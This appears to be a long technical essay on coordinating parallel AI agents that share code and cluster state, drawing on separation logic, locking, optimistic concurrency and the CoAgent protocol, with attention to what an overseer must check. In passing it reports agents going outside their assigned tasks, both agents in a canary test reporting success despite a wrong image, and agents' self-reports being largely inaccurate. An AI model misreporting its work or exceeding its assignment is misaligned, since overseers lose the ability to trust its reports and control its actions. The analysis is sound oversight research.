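In real work, nobody has a reference solution to show which files the agent will need. *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (Fattha, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict these files, using 105 issues from Python projects that each required changes to several files. The predictions were scored with F1, which combines the share of predicted files that were right with the share of the right files that the model found, and has a maximum of 1.

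A small model scored 0.199 when it saw only the issue and 0.695 when it could explore the repository over many turns. Codex with a larger model scored 0.751. Exploration helps a lot, but it requires the orchestrator to do part of the task before dividing it up.

A planner is also more likely to miss a file when a task needs more of them. Suppose it has a 75% chance of finding each necessary file, independently of the others. It would find all the files for a four-file task only 32% of the time. The rest of the time, a strict broker would block at least one necessary edit. Fattha and colleagues found that 86% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, change more than one file.

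The methods tested largely missed new files, which no search of the repository can find because they don't exist yet. They also largely missed documentation, which often has to change along with the code although no dependency in the code connects them.

Following dependencies in the code doesn't reliably show which code an agent needs to own. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (2026) uses them to list everything a change might affect, which includes many things it doesn't. Language models then remove irrelevant entries, but they sometimes remove relevant ones too. Even the best version missed many affected parts of the code. Assigning ownership from the unfiltered list would probably make agents wait for each other unnecessarily, while using the filtered list would block some edits they need to make.

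Better information about a task's boundary can reduce both unnecessary and missing edits. In a pilot with 40 tasks, *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) gave agents explicit information about the roles of different files and other artifacts. Unnecessary edits fell from 56 to 22, missing edits fell from 62 to 34, and the number of tasks that passed the required tests rose from 11 to 26. The 34 edits still missing show that an agent's idea of its task can remain incomplete even with this information.

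All three studies looked only at which parts of a project need to change, but a footprint also includes reads. A footprint also depends on the solution, because two agents with the same task may choose different approaches and need different files.

Lin's team at Cursor eventually stopped trying to prevent every overlap. In its final design, each worker has its own copy of the repository, and several workers sometimes change the same code. The team had found that requiring every commit to be completely correct slowed the whole system, because many agents rushed to fix the same error and some went outside their assigned tasks. Lin reports a peak of about 1,000 commits an hour after the team accepted a small, steady rate of errors, and suggests a final pass to repair the code before release. This approach may suit a project that can tolerate temporary errors. But local checks are no longer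 sufficient when workers' changes overlap, so the overseer has to judge the combined result.

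## Reading what another agent may change

Agents can interfere even when no two change the same resource, because one may rely on something another is changing. This happened on Lyu and colleagues' server cluster, where a trial release ended up with a faulty software image.

### The canary case, second by second

Lyu and colleagues ran the test on Kubernetes, a system that manages programs on a cluster of servers. A Kubernetes *deployment* specifies which image a service runs and how many copies of it. A faulty update had put the wrong image on three deployments, named geo, profile and reservation, and the repair agent had to find and fix them. The canary agent had to prepare a trial release, called a canary release, from whatever image geo was running.

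| Time | Action | Effect |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Before 4.5 s | The repair agent lists all deployments | It plans to fix three |
| 4.5 s | The canary agent reads geo's image | It gets the wrong image |
| 6.1 s | The canary agent creates a deployment called geo-canary with that image | The repair agent's list is now out of date |
| 8.2 s | The repair agent fixes the three deployments on its list | geo-canary keeps the wrong image |

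The repair agent's closing check showed geo-canary, but the agent judged it outside the incident. Both agents reported success. No alarm went off, because geo-canary would not run any copies until the release.

The agents' writes never overlapped, since one changed existing deployments and the other created a new one. Giving each agent a private copy of the configuration wouldn't have helped either, because a merge would have found no conflict. But running the agents one after the other would have worked in either order. If the repair agent goes first, the canary agent copies the correct image. If the canary agent goes first, the repair agent fixes all four faulty deployments.

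Both agents acted on a *stale read*, a value an agent still relies on after another agent has changed it. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives a simpler example. An agent reads in a shop's config file that orders of 100 or more ship free. Somebody then lowers the threshold to 50, but the agent still says that an order of 60 doesn't qualify, because its transcript contains the old number. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that agents leave a lot of time for this to happen. A model may reason for minutes between reading a file and acting on it, while a simple tool call takes milliseconds.

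### Shares that permit reading

Lyu and colleagues explain the canary case with database theory. Judging by its rules, separation logic would also have rejected this division of the work. A footprint includes reads, so the canary agent's precondition must include geo's image. The repair agent changes that image, so its precondition must include it too. No resource can be in two separate portions of the state, so the parallel rule doesn't apply.

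The original rules are stricter than necessary, since they also stop two agents from reading the same resource when nobody is changing it. Bornat, Calcagno and colleagues (2005), in *Permission Accounting in Separation Logic*, relaxed them by adopting Boyland's idea of *fractional permissions*. The assertion x ↦(z) v means "I own a share z of cell x, which contains v". A share is greater than 0 and at most 1, and four rules apply:

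- Any share permits reading.
- Only the whole, 1, permits writing to the cell or deleting it.
- The holder of a share can split it and later recombine the pieces, so x ↦(1) v is equivalent to x ↦(0.5) v * x ↦(0.5) v.
- The shares of one cell cannot add up to more than 1.

In an example from Bornat and colleagues, a program stores 7 in cell x and gives half of its permission to each of two processes. One process reads the cell and computes 7 − 1 = 6, while the other reads it and computes 7 + 1 = 8. When both have finished, the program recombines the halves and can delete the cell. A process can read with a share of 0.1 as well as with 0.9. While it keeps that share, no other process can collect the full permission needed to write, so the value cannot change.

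Calcagno and colleagues include memory with fractional permissions among their separation algebras, so the general soundness proof also applies to it, as long as the commands are local. Two portions of this memory may both contain a cell if they agree on its content and their shares of it total at most 1.

In the canary case, the repair agent needs a share of 1 in geo's image to change it, and the canary agent needs some share z greater than 0 to read it. The total is 1 + z, which exceeds 1 however small z is. An orchestrator that tracked these shares would not start both agents at once.

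The canary agent could return its share of geo's image right after reading it, which would let the repair agent take full ownership. But a specification can only mention resources that its agent owns a share of. Without that share, the canary agent could establish that geo-canary runs the image the agent read earlier, but not that geo-canary matches geo. An overseer who wanted the two to match would see that the postcondition was too weak.

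In the online shop, agents P and S could each hold half of the permission for the config file, like two read-only borrows in Rust, so agent P would no longer need a private copy of the currency setting. Bornat and colleagues also describe *counting permissions*, for programs where the number of readers isn't known in advance. A central holder gives out read permissions, counts them, and may write only when all of them have been returned. An orchestrator could manage the config file this way.

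Several automatic verifiers, including VerCors, VeriFast and Viper, support fractional permissions, according to *Sound Automation of Magic Wands* (2022). Checking each part separately has been harder to automate. In *Compositional Verification in Concurrent Separation Logic with Permissions Regions*, Le (2025) describes a prototype that works out the frame for each call or process by itself. Le tested the prototype on 10 concurrent programs.

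### A deployment that did not exist yet

Shares in existing deployments can't solve a separate problem with the repair agent's list. Suppose the canary agent had copied the wrong image from an archive instead of from geo. The canary agent would then not need geo, profile or reservation, so the repair agent could own all three entirely. But it would still miss geo-canary, because nobody could own a share in that deployment before it existed.

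"List all deployments" is not a local action because, like the command that counted the allocated cells, it gives a different result when another agent creates something. The repair agent's postcondition, "No deployment runs the wrong image", has the same problem because it covers every deployment in the cluster, including any that another agent creates.

As in the logic for POSIX file systems, the orchestrator can treat the list of names as a resource. Listing the deployments would require a share of that list, and creating one would require all of it. The repair agent needs its share until it finishes and the canary agent needs the whole list, so the shares again add up to more than 1. This analysis, also an inference from the logic, gives the orchestrator a second, independent reason not to run these two agents at the same time.

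### The cost of reserving what agents read

Fractional permissions allow plenty of parallel work if agents read little of what others change, but coding agents read a lot. In one small repository mentioned earlier, an agent read 45 of the 55 files. If two agents each read that many, at least 35 files are in both footprints, and neither agent may change any of them. As with borrowing, an agent can't simply return its share when it closes a file, since it may still rely on what it read.

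Assigning each agent different files to edit doesn't remove these dependencies. In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, a manager divided programming projects among up to four agents. Of the resulting tasks, 91.4% covered a single file, but half showed signs of depending on code elsewhere.

An orchestrator that reserves everything its agents might read will often have to run them one at a time. If it reserves only what they write, the canary failure can occur.

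### Results as if the agents had taken turns

Databases usually let transactions use the same data and restrict the results instead. A run is *serialisable* if it is equivalent to running the participants one at a time in some order. Lyu and colleagues apply this to agents. Each agent must see what it would have seen at its place in the order, and the final state must be the one that order would have produced.

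The canary run fails because no serial order fits both agents' reads. The canary agent read geo's image before the repair, so it would have to run first. The repair agent listed the deployments before geo-canary existed, so it would also have to run first. If only one of these reads had happened too early, the run would have matched a serial order and the canary would have ended up with the correct image. The permission rules would have rejected that harmless run too, so serialisability allows more parallel work than they do.

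Serialisability gives the overseer a weaker guarantee than disjoint ownership, under which every agent's postcondition is still true at the end. In a serialisable run, a later agent may undo an earlier agent's work. For example, if agent P sets the shop's free-shipping threshold to 40 euros and agent S then sets it to 60, the run is serialisable, but agent P's postcondition is false at the end.

An overseer would therefore need to check more than each agent's own specification. Each agent's precondition must be true in the state that the earlier agents leave, and each later agent must preserve the earlier postconditions that still matter. With thirty agents in a fixed order, that could mean comparing 435 pairs of agents. This is still easier than considering how their individual steps might interleave, because the overseer can treat each agent's whole task as a single step.

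### Locks until the end

*Two-phase locking* is a standard way to make a run serialisable. A transaction takes a shared lock before reading something and an exclusive lock before writing to it. In the version Lyu and colleagues tested, the transaction keeps all its locks until it finishes. Shared and exclusive locks correspond closely to partial and whole permissions, but the transaction acquires them while it runs.

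In the canary case, the two agents blocked each other after about 16 seconds:

1. Both agents read widely at the start, and each held shared locks on what it had read.
2. The canary agent tried to create geo-canary, but the repair agent had locked the list of deployments.
3. The repair agent tried to change geo, but the canary agent had locked geo's image.

These two waits match the two faults that the permission accounts would have found. The system resolved the deadlock by cancelling the canary agent's work and restarting it. The result was correct but took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 when the agents ran one after the other.

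Shorter locks would reduce the waiting but wouldn't prevent the failure. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tested locks that last for a single tool call, which leave the data unlocked while the agent plans between reading and writing. In a simulation with four agents competing over the same orders, these locks allowed an average of 4.91 violations per run, compared with 4.97 with no protection. A lock on the whole workflow prevented all violations but made agents wait even when they were working on different orders.

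### Checking before the work becomes final

*Optimistic concurrency control* lets each transaction run without locks. The system records what the transaction reads and holds its writes in a private buffer. Before making the writes final, it checks whether another transaction has changed anything this one read. If so, this transaction starts again.

In the canary test, the canary agent had read the whole cluster's configuration, so each of the three repairs conflicted with something it had read. The repair agent finished first, and the canary agent had to discard about 32 seconds of work in a run that took 63.7 seconds in total. Lyu and colleagues add that a live cluster has no such buffer.

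The check works only if the system has a record of everything the agent relied on. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) gives the example of an agent that orders steel for a beam using a price quoted for version 3 of the design. If the design is now at version 4, the system should reject the order, but it can do so only if it recorded which version the agent read.

Recording the reads is difficult, however. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a program that uses agents' web requests to shared documents to infer what they have read. In the main test, requests from a single step accounted for only 26.1% of the reads. Remembering requests from earlier steps increased coverage, but Khan estimates that it stayed below 70%. The agents' own reports were not a reliable substitute, since a human reviewer found that 49% of the uses they reported were not genuine. Omissions are dangerous. When Mohammadi and colleagues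 declared each action's resources too narrowly, 66 violations got through in 200 trials.

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* describes a method that checks the version of every file an agent has read each time the agent writes. Because the check runs at each write, a rejected agent can revise one edit and keep the rest of its work. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the method passed an average of 82.5% of the tests in each project, compared with 63.8% for agents in separate worktrees and 66.4% for a single agent. With two other models, it also beat separate worktrees but did slightly worse than a single agent.

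A similar check would probably have missed the canary failure. When the canary agent created geo-canary at 6.1 seconds, nobody had yet changed geo's image, so the system would have accepted the write. It could have rejected the repair agent's first fix at 8.2 seconds, but only if it treated the list of deployments as something the agent had read. A version number for each existing deployment would not have been enough.

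The measured overhead of optimistic control varies. In Mohammadi and colleagues' tests, it rejected an average of three attempts per run with four competing agents and seven with eight. But Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, found that a form of optimistic control increased token use by only about 8% on one workload and did not clearly increase it on others. Locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Optimistic control probably used fewer tokens there because a retry repeated only a single cycle of reading, generating and writing, which is much less than an agent's whole task.

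### Notify the agent and let it repair its work

Lyu and colleagues' own system, CoAgent, neither blocks the agents nor restarts them. When something an agent has read changes, CoAgent notifies the agent, and the model decides what to do. The protocol works as follows:

1. **Order.** CoAgent gives every agent a place in a serial order before the work starts.
2. **Declared tools.** Each tool declares what it reads and writes. Where possible, it also provides a way to undo each write.
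3. **Reads.** An agent sees the changes made so far by agents before it in the order, but not those made by agents after it.
4. **Writes.** A write takes effect immediately. If it arrives after a write that should follow it, CoAgent undoes the later one where necessary and applies both in the right order.
5. **Notifications.** When an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has read, CoAgent sends the later agent the new value. The model then decides whether its plan depends on that value, and if so, repairs the affected work.

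Some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, have no undo. CoAgent delays them until all earlier agents have finished.

The fixed order also prevents endless repairs. Suppose x and y both start at 16, one agent must set x to half of y, and the other must set y to half of x. If each notifies the other of its changes, x becomes 8, y becomes 4, x becomes 2, and so on. With a fixed order, the first agent sets x to 8, the second sets y to 4, and both stop.

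In the canary case, the repair agent came first in the order. When it changed geo's image, CoAgent notified the canary agent, which read the image again, used a single command to update the image in geo-canary, and kept the rest of its work. It finished this correction 6.4 seconds after the repair agent's change. The whole run took 32.8 seconds, a second longer than the uncoordinated run that had produced the wrong result.

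Lyu and colleagues compared the methods on ten pairs of tasks, half simulated office work and half repairs on a live cluster. They designed the second task in each pair to conflict with the first, and ran each method ten times on every pair. The speeds and token use below are relative to running the agents one after the other.

| Method | Speed | Main cost or failure |
| :- | -: | :- |
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | Only 13% of trials gave a correct result |
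| Two-phase locking | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 times | 0.95 restarts per trial and 1.83 times the tokens |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | About 5% fewer correct results than in serial runs, and 1.15 times the tokens |

CoAgent kept most of the speed of uncoordinated work and produced correct results far more often. Every pair was designed to conflict, so the 13% doesn't estimate how often uncoordinated agents succeed in general, and locking and restarting would probably add less overhead on tasks that rarely conflict. The tests also used only two agents at a time.

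### When the guarantee depends on the model's judgement

Lyu and colleagues sketch a proof that CoAgent's results are serialisable, but the proof relies on assumptions about the agents. One is that they act only through tools with accurate declarations, which rules out an ordinary shell. A separate agent can write such tools on request, and it built 25 over 71 cluster tasks. Another assumption is that a notified agent correctly judges whether the change matters and repairs everything that depended on it.

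The second assumption failed in 5 of 100 trials, when an agent misjudged the relevance of a notification it had received. The trials used DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model, and Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better. But the risk of a misjudgement grows with the number of conflicts in a job. If each conflict carried an independent 5% risk, a job with ten of them would have about a 40% chance of at least one misjudgement.

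Liu and colleagues found higher error rates in a different test. Three models, including Claude Sonnet 5, answered 40 questions from a set of files. Right after a model read a key fact, the test changed that fact in the file, so the version in the transcript was no longer true. The models answered all 40 questions correctly when the files stayed the same.

| What the model received after the change | Correct answers, across the three models |
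| :- | -: |
| Nothing | 37.5% to 60% |
| A notice that the file had changed | 57.5% to 77.5% |
| The old and new text side by side | 77.5% to 95% |
| A transcript with the old text corrected or removed | 100% |

CoAgent's notifications include the new value, so the third row is the closest comparison. The models in that row still failed 5% to 22.5% of the time. Correcting the transcript worked best because the model no longer had to notice the contradiction. But the models in this test only answered questions. An agent that had already done work based on the old value, as the canary agent had, would still need to repair that work.

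Models sometimes avoid overwriting another edit even when they aren't told about it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested what happens when somebody else edits a file that a coding agent is about to write. Of three command-line agents, only Claude Code's own write tool rejects a write based on a stale read. Even so, the other edit survived in all 99 valid runs with real models, because the model reread the file or only added to it.

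An overseer can reduce this dependence on the model by keeping each CoAgent notification with the agent's response to it. For the canary agent, the record would contain the new image for geo and the command that updated geo-canary. If an agent dismissed a notification, the overseer could compare the value the other agent changed with the dismissing agent's specification and final result. This check would cover only conflicts that CoAgent had recorded.

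## State that several agents must change

Fractional permissions let many agents read a resource, but only while nobody writes to it. Some resources need several writers. Suppose the online shop starts selling abroad, and its config file now contains a list of currencies and a table of rounding rules. Agent P is setting prices for Switzerland and must add Swiss francs. Agent S must add Danish kroner because a new carrier charges in that currency. The checkout looks up the rounding rule for the customer's currency and crashes if the rule is missing. If either agent owned the file for its whole task, the other would have to wait.

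### A lock and its invariant

Concurrent separation logic assigns such a file to a lock, and an agent owns the file only while it holds the lock. A *lock invariant* describes the file whenever nobody holds the lock. For the shop it could be:

- *currencies*: I own the config file, and every currency on its list has a rounding rule.

Gotsman, Berdine and Cook (2011), in *Precision and the Conjunction Rule in Concurrent Separation Logic*, give one rule for acquiring a lock and one for releasing it. With I for the lock invariant and P for whatever else the agent owns, they are:

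- {P} acquire {P * I}
- {P * I} release {P}

Acquiring the lock adds the file to the agent's portion of the state, and the agent may assume that the invariant is true. The agent must make the invariant true again before it releases the lock, and then it loses the file. Together the two rules cover a complete visit:

from {P * I} C {Q * I}, infer {P} acquire; C; release {Q}

Agent S's visit to the config file goes like this:

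| Step | What agent S owns | Currencies with a rounding rule |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Before | `shipping/` | Agent S may assume nothing |
| Acquire the lock | `shipping/` and the config file | All on the list |
| Add kroner to the list | `shipping/` and the config file | All except kroner |
| Add a rounding rule for kroner | `shipping/` and the config file | All on the list |
| Release the lock | `shipping/` | Agent S may assume nothing |

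The invariant is false after the third step, but this does no harm because no other agent may use the file until agent S releases the lock. The overseer can check this visit without looking at agent P's work, as long as agent P also restores the invariant every time. The orchestrator must make the invariant true before the agents start. When they have all finished, it gets the file back with the invariant true.

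In *Local Reasoning for Storable Locks and Threads*, Gotsman, Berdine and colleagues distinguish the right to try for a lock from the right to use what it protects. An agent waiting for the lock has only the first right. In their system, a thread that tries to acquire a lock it already holds waits forever. An agent could easily get stuck this way by taking the lock and then running a script that also tries to take it.

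### Keeping what each agent added

The invariant *currencies* doesn't guarantee that both agents' additions survive. Consider this sequence:

1. Agent S acquires the lock, reads the config file and releases the lock while it plans its edit.
2. Agent P acquires the lock, adds francs with a rounding rule and releases it.
3. Agent S acquires the lock again and replaces the file with its old copy, to which it has added kroner and a rounding rule.

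Francs have disappeared from the file, even though both agents followed the lock rules and *currencies* was true at every release. Database researchers call this a *lost update*.

A stronger invariant rules it out. Each agent keeps a record of the currencies it has added, and the agent and the lock each hold half of the permission for that record. The new invariant is that the list contains the original currencies and everything in both records, and that all of them have rounding rules. An agent needs both halves to change a record, so it can change its own only while it holds the lock and can never change the other agent's. In step 3, agent S would now break the invariant, because agent P's record contains francs and the file doesn't. When both agents have finished, their records and the invariant together imply that the list contains francs and kroner.

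The same method handles the earlier example in which one process adds 1 to x and another adds 2. Suppose a lock protects x, which starts at 0, and p and s record how much the first and second processes have added. The invariant is x = p + s. At the end p = 1 and s = 2, so x = 3. The verifier checks each process against the invariant without using the other process's proof.

### Handing a finished file to a reviewer

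A review may take an hour, which is a long time to hold a lock. Separation logic offers an alternative, in which one process gives a resource to another and the lock protects only the handover. Brookes and O'Hearn illustrate this with a buffer that has room for one pointer. In the shop, the buffer could be a review tray that has room for one file path. Agent P puts the path of `pricing/rounding.py` in the tray, and a reviewing agent takes it out. The tray's lock has this invariant:

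- *tray*: if the tray is full, it owns the file at the path it contains, and if it is empty, it owns no file.

The two operations then have these specifications:

- {I own `rounding.py`} put its path in the tray {I own nothing}
- {I own nothing} take a path from the tray {I own the file at that path}

When agent P releases the lock, the tray is full, so the state it must give up includes ownership of the file. The reviewer gains ownership when it acquires the lock, and can then release the lock and read the file for as long as necessary. Brookes and O'Hearn use the term "daring concurrency" for programs like this, which safely use shared state outside any lock.

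Agent P still knows the path, just as the sender in the original example still has the pointer, but it has lost the right to use the file. In O'Hearn's 2009 slides, the proof cannot continue if the sender tries to delete the memory cell after sending it, because the sender no longer owns anything. In the shop, if agent P kept its access, it could overwrite a correction or edit the file after the review, and the reviewer's approval would then apply to a version that no longer exists. The file's path and contents remain in agent P's transcript, so it may well return to the file later to tidy something up. Having a broker withdraw agent P's write access is therefore safer than telling agent P not to edit the file. A reviewer that rejects the file can return both the file and its ownership through a second tray.

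The tray's code doesn't determine whether ownership moves. If the invariant were instead that the tray never owns a file, the same code would pass on only the path, and agent P would still own the file. A message such as "rounding.py is ready" is ambiguous in the same way, so the orchestrator has to specify whether it transfers ownership.

Permissions can also determine who cleans up. In an example from Gotsman and colleagues, several threads share a packet of data, and the last one to finish must delete it. Each starts with an equal share of the permission for the packet's lock and leaves its share with the lock when it finishes. The last thread can therefore collect all the shares, which together give it the right to delete the packet. Thirty agents that share a test database could use the same method to prevent any of them from deleting it too early.

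### Why invariants must be precise

Reynolds's counterexample, which delayed the soundness proof of concurrent separation logic, used an invariant that left unclear what the lock protected. O'Hearn calls an assertion *precise* if every state contains at most one portion that satisfies it. The invariant *currencies* is precise because only the config file can satisfy it. An assertion like "cell x contains 0, or I own nothing" is not precise, because in a memory where x contains 0, both the cell and the empty portion satisfy it.

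Reynolds used the invariant "true", which every portion satisfies. Suppose an agent owns exactly one file, acquires a lock with this invariant, does nothing and releases the lock. The lock rules allow two proofs about this program:

- {I own one file} acquire; release {I own one file}. The agent kept its file.
- {I own one file} acquire; release {I own nothing}. The agent left its file with the lock, and the invariant is still true.

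Each proof is acceptable on its own. The trouble comes from the *conjunction rule*, a standard rule of Hoare logic for combining two proofs about the same program:

from {P1} C {Q1} and {P2} C {Q2}, infer {P1 ∧ P2} C {Q1 ∧ Q2}

Here it gives the postcondition "I own one file and I own nothing", which is false in every state. The program does finish, so the logic has proved something false.

Gotsman, Berdine and Cook showed two ways to avoid this. The logic is sound if every lock invariant is precise, or if the verifier gives up the conjunction rule. They explain that the two proofs divide the state between the agent and the lock in conflicting ways. That division exists only in the proofs and does not affect how the program runs, so no test of the program could reveal the conflict.

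Imprecise invariants are useful because automatic tools often produce them. One common definition of "a chain of cells from X to Y" is imprecise when the chain contains a loop. If X points to Y, Y to Z, and Z back to Y, the chain may end the first time it reaches Y or the second. Tools use this definition because it supports some deductions that a precise one doesn't.

An overseer of AI agents should probably choose precise invariants, because combining separate reviews of the same work is a form of the conjunction rule. Suppose a lock protects "the shared settings", and two reviewers examine agent S's change. One assumes the settings include the `.env` file, so agent S gave it up when it released the lock, while the other assumes agent S kept the file. Each review may be correct under its own assumption, but the overseer can't rely on both. An exact list of the files each lock protects prevents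 this conflict.

### Shared state without a lock

Some programs change shared state without locks. The *rely-guarantee* method, which Cliff Jones introduced in the early 1980s, adds two conditions to a specification:

{P, rely} C {guarantee, Q}

The *rely* describes the changes C can tolerate from others, and the *guarantee* describes the changes C may make. Both compare the state immediately before and after a single step.

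Suppose agents P and S write to the config file one entry at a time, without a lock. Their conditions could be:

| Agent | Rely | Guarantee |
| :- | :- | :- |
| P | Nobody else removes or changes a currency or a rounding rule | I only add currencies and rounding rules |
| S | Nobody else changes the free-shipping threshold | I change the threshold or add currencies and rounding rules, and remove nothing |

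The verifier then checks three things:

- **Steps.** Every step of an agent must satisfy its own guarantee.
- **Assumptions.** Everything an agent assumes must stay true under any change that its rely allows. For agent P, "the list includes francs" passes this check. "The list has exactly two currencies" fails, because agent S may add another.
- **Compatibility.** Each agent's guarantee must satisfy every other agent's rely. Here agent P never touches the threshold, and agent S never removes or changes an existing currency or rounding rule.

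The order of an agent's steps matters more without a lock. Agent S has to add the rounding rule before it adds kroner, because a customer could reach the checkout between the two steps. A lock would have let S add kroner first.

Even reading shared state requires care. Hayes, Jones and Meinicke (2024), in *Reasoning about expression evaluation under interference*, point out that the usual rules let a verifier copy a test from the program into the proof as a fact, which is unsafe if another process can change the variables involved. For example, x + x may be odd if x changes between the two reads. Similarly, if agent S sees that kroner are missing from the list, and agent P adds them before S does, the list may contain kroner twice.

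Rely-guarantee reasoning needs far fewer checks than Owicki and Gries's method, but more than ownership. Take the earlier example of agents with 10 steps and 11 assertions each:

| Method | Checks for 5 agents | Checks for 30 agents |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Owicki and Gries | 2,200 | 95,700 |
| Rely-guarantee | 125 | 1,500 |
| Disjoint ownership | 10 | 435 |

These numbers leave out the ordinary proof of each agent's own work. Of the 1,500 rely-guarantee checks, 630 concern a single agent's steps and assertions. Each of the other 870 compares one agent's guarantee with another's rely, so it doesn't involve any agent's code. If all the agents have the same rely and the same guarantee, one comparison replaces all 870.

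The main drawback of rely-guarantee is the extra specification it requires. In the parallel mergesort example from O'Hearn's slides, each process has to specify that no other process touches its part of the array and that it touches only its own part. In separation logic, ownership already implies both conditions. An orchestrator could therefore use ownership wherever possible and write rely and guarantee conditions only for state that agents must share. Brookes and O'Hearn describe several later logics that combine the two methods.

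For an AI agent, a written guarantee is only an instruction. A broker can enforce a simple guarantee, for example by refusing any write that removes an entry, but it can't easily enforce a guarantee that every new rounding rule is correct for its country.

### The to-do list that disappeared

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, studied what goes wrong when agents read shared state, spend time generating an answer and then write. One case is a real bug in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance. In May 2026, a user reported that a to-do list was visible while the agents worked but vanished when they finished.

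Deer-flow uses LangGraph, an agent framework that by default keeps only the last value written to a shared field. A later component sent an update with an empty to-do field, which overwrote the list without producing an error. Khan reproduced the loss with two to-do items. Both survived once the field had a *reducer*, a function that merges a new value with the existing one.

Khan then used Verus, a tool for checking proofs about programs, to verify this kind of fix on a simplified model of LangGraph. The first proof shows that with a reducer that appends, the final value is always the initial value followed by every contribution. This property is very close to the invariant with a record for each agent. A second proof shows that the default setting can lose a contribution.

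The real fix caused another problem, because a different component defined the same field with an incompatible type. Removing the reducer made the first bug return. Khan concludes that the hard part is getting all the components to follow the same rule.

Letta, a platform where agents can share a block of memory, loses updates in the same way. Khan asked four agents to read a shared plan and append their next steps at the same time. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared. Letta's documentation warns about this and recommends that each agent write to its own section, which is a simple form of exclusive ownership.

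Khan also defined four subtler failures:

- **Stale generation:** an agent writes its result after a stale read.
- **Phantom tool:** a tool that the agent planned to use disappears before the agent calls it.
- **Causal cascade:** an agent's work remains in place after somebody has withdrawn the work it was based on.
- **Tool-effect reordering:** an agent's actions take effect in a different order from the one it intended.

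How often stale generation occurs depends on how the agents share state. Khan found none in 600 recorded runs from six agent frameworks, but few of those runs involved agents that read shared state and later wrote to it. In a test where a planner, an executor and a monitor shared a workspace, stale generation occurred in 90 of 100 runs.

### The price of preventing stale writes

Khan found that locking could more than double token use, while snapshot isolation, a form of optimistic control, added about 8% on one task. Locking added the most tokens on a task in which three agents in turn reported, prioritised and resolved a support ticket. It added few or none on two simpler tasks.

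Snapshot isolation uses more tokens as more writes are rejected, because each rejection wastes roughly one generation. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, token use rose by about 15% when the system rejected 14% of the attempts.

Token counts can make a method look better than it is. When an editor and a reviewer changed the same document, both methods discarded the reviewer's write in every session, so they saved tokens partly by losing work. The basic version of snapshot isolation also missed stale reads in 3 of 100 support-ticket sessions. In those sessions, an agent read an old ticket and passed on its decision without writing anything to the shared state, so the system had no write to check.

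Khan's model assumes that agents are deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output. Language models usually don't behave this way, although some systems record outputs and replay them exactly. The proofs about detecting and preventing stale generation don't depend on this assumption. It is needed only for the further conclusion that the agent would have acted differently if it had read the current value.

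Khan tested that conclusion by giving agents the current value and comparing the results. A reviewer changed its decision in all 43 cases, an engineer in 18 of 33, and an editor writing a new definition in none of 100. A stale read can therefore affect one agent's work but not another's.

### What the overseer has to check

With disjoint ownership, the overseer could check each agent's result against its own specification. Shared state adds the following checks:

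| Arrangement | For each agent | Across agents |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Lock | It used the state only while holding the lock, and the invariant was true at every release | All agents used the same lock and invariant, and the invariant was true at the start |
| Ownership transfer | It did not use the resource after handing it over | No two agents owned the resource at the same time |
| Rely-guarantee | Every change satisfied its guarantee, and its assumptions stayed true under its rely | Each guarantee satisfied every other agent's rely |

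The overseer can't make these checks from the final files alone. Agent S might release the lock before adding the rounding rule for kroner, then add the rule after acquiring the lock again. The config file would look correct at the end, but agent P could have run its tests on the broken version in between. The overseer needs a log of every acquisition, release and write, or a broker that tests the invariant before each release.

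A broker's test covers only the conditions somebody wrote down. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* describes a trial in which a small program checked preconditions and postconditions before letting an agent act. It blocked 67% of the unsafe actions the researchers had inserted, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns. The researchers could see from the log which conditions they would have to extend to catch the rest.

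The overseer must also confirm that each agent's actions took effect in the right order, since a local proof assumes they did. Khan tested LangGraph's standard component for running tools, which starts all the calls from one model response at once. The task was to create a database, prepare it in three steps and then open it to live traffic. GPT-4o mini put several calls into one response in all 30 runs, and in 22 of them the actions finished out of order. In some, the system sent live traffic to a database that did not exist yet. The delays were simulated, but the framework and the model's calls were real. The transcript still listed the results in the intended order, so an overseer who read only the transcript would have missed the mistake. Running the calls one at a time kept the actions in order.

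Finally, the orchestrator has to watch for deadlocks. Two agents that wait for each other's locks never finish, so neither violates its specification. The orchestrator can prevent deadlocks by having every agent acquire locks in the same order, or detect them with a time limit.

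## From correct parts to a correct whole

The six-line derivation for agents P and S ended with two postconditions, which together may not guarantee what the shop's owner wanted. The overseer has to check this separately.

### Three obligations

Let P describe the state before the work starts, G the goal and R the frame. An overseer who wants to rely on separate checks of two agents has to establish three things:

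- *The split:* P implies P1 * P2 * R. The initial state divides into the two agents' preconditions and the frame.
- *The local checks:* {P1} C1 {Q1} and {P2} C2 {Q2}. Each agent's work meets its own specification.
- *The join condition:* Q1 * Q2 * R implies G. The results, together with everything the agents left alone, amount to what somebody wanted.

The parallel rule and the frame rule combine the local checks into {P1 * P2 * R} C1 ‖ C2 {Q1 * Q2 * R}. Hoare's *rule of consequence* lets a verifier assume more at the start or conclude less at the end. Applying it with the split and the join condition gives {P} C1 ‖ C2 {G}. This result is established for programs, but its application to agents remains an analogy.

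Exclusive ownership helps with the split and the local checks but not with the join condition, which depends on what the postconditions mean rather than which resources they mention. The overseer still has to check the join condition, although comparing a few specifications with a goal is usually much less work than comparing two agents' code.

### Cents and euros

The shop's checkout page belongs to the frame, so neither agent changes it. The page gets the price of an order from the code in `pricing/`, passes that number to the code in `shipping/`, and displays the number that comes back. Let p be the price of an order in euros, and d(p) the delivery charge, which is 0 from 50 euros upwards and 4.90 below that. Suppose the specifications now include these statements:

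- Q1: pricing returns the price as a whole number of cents, 100p.
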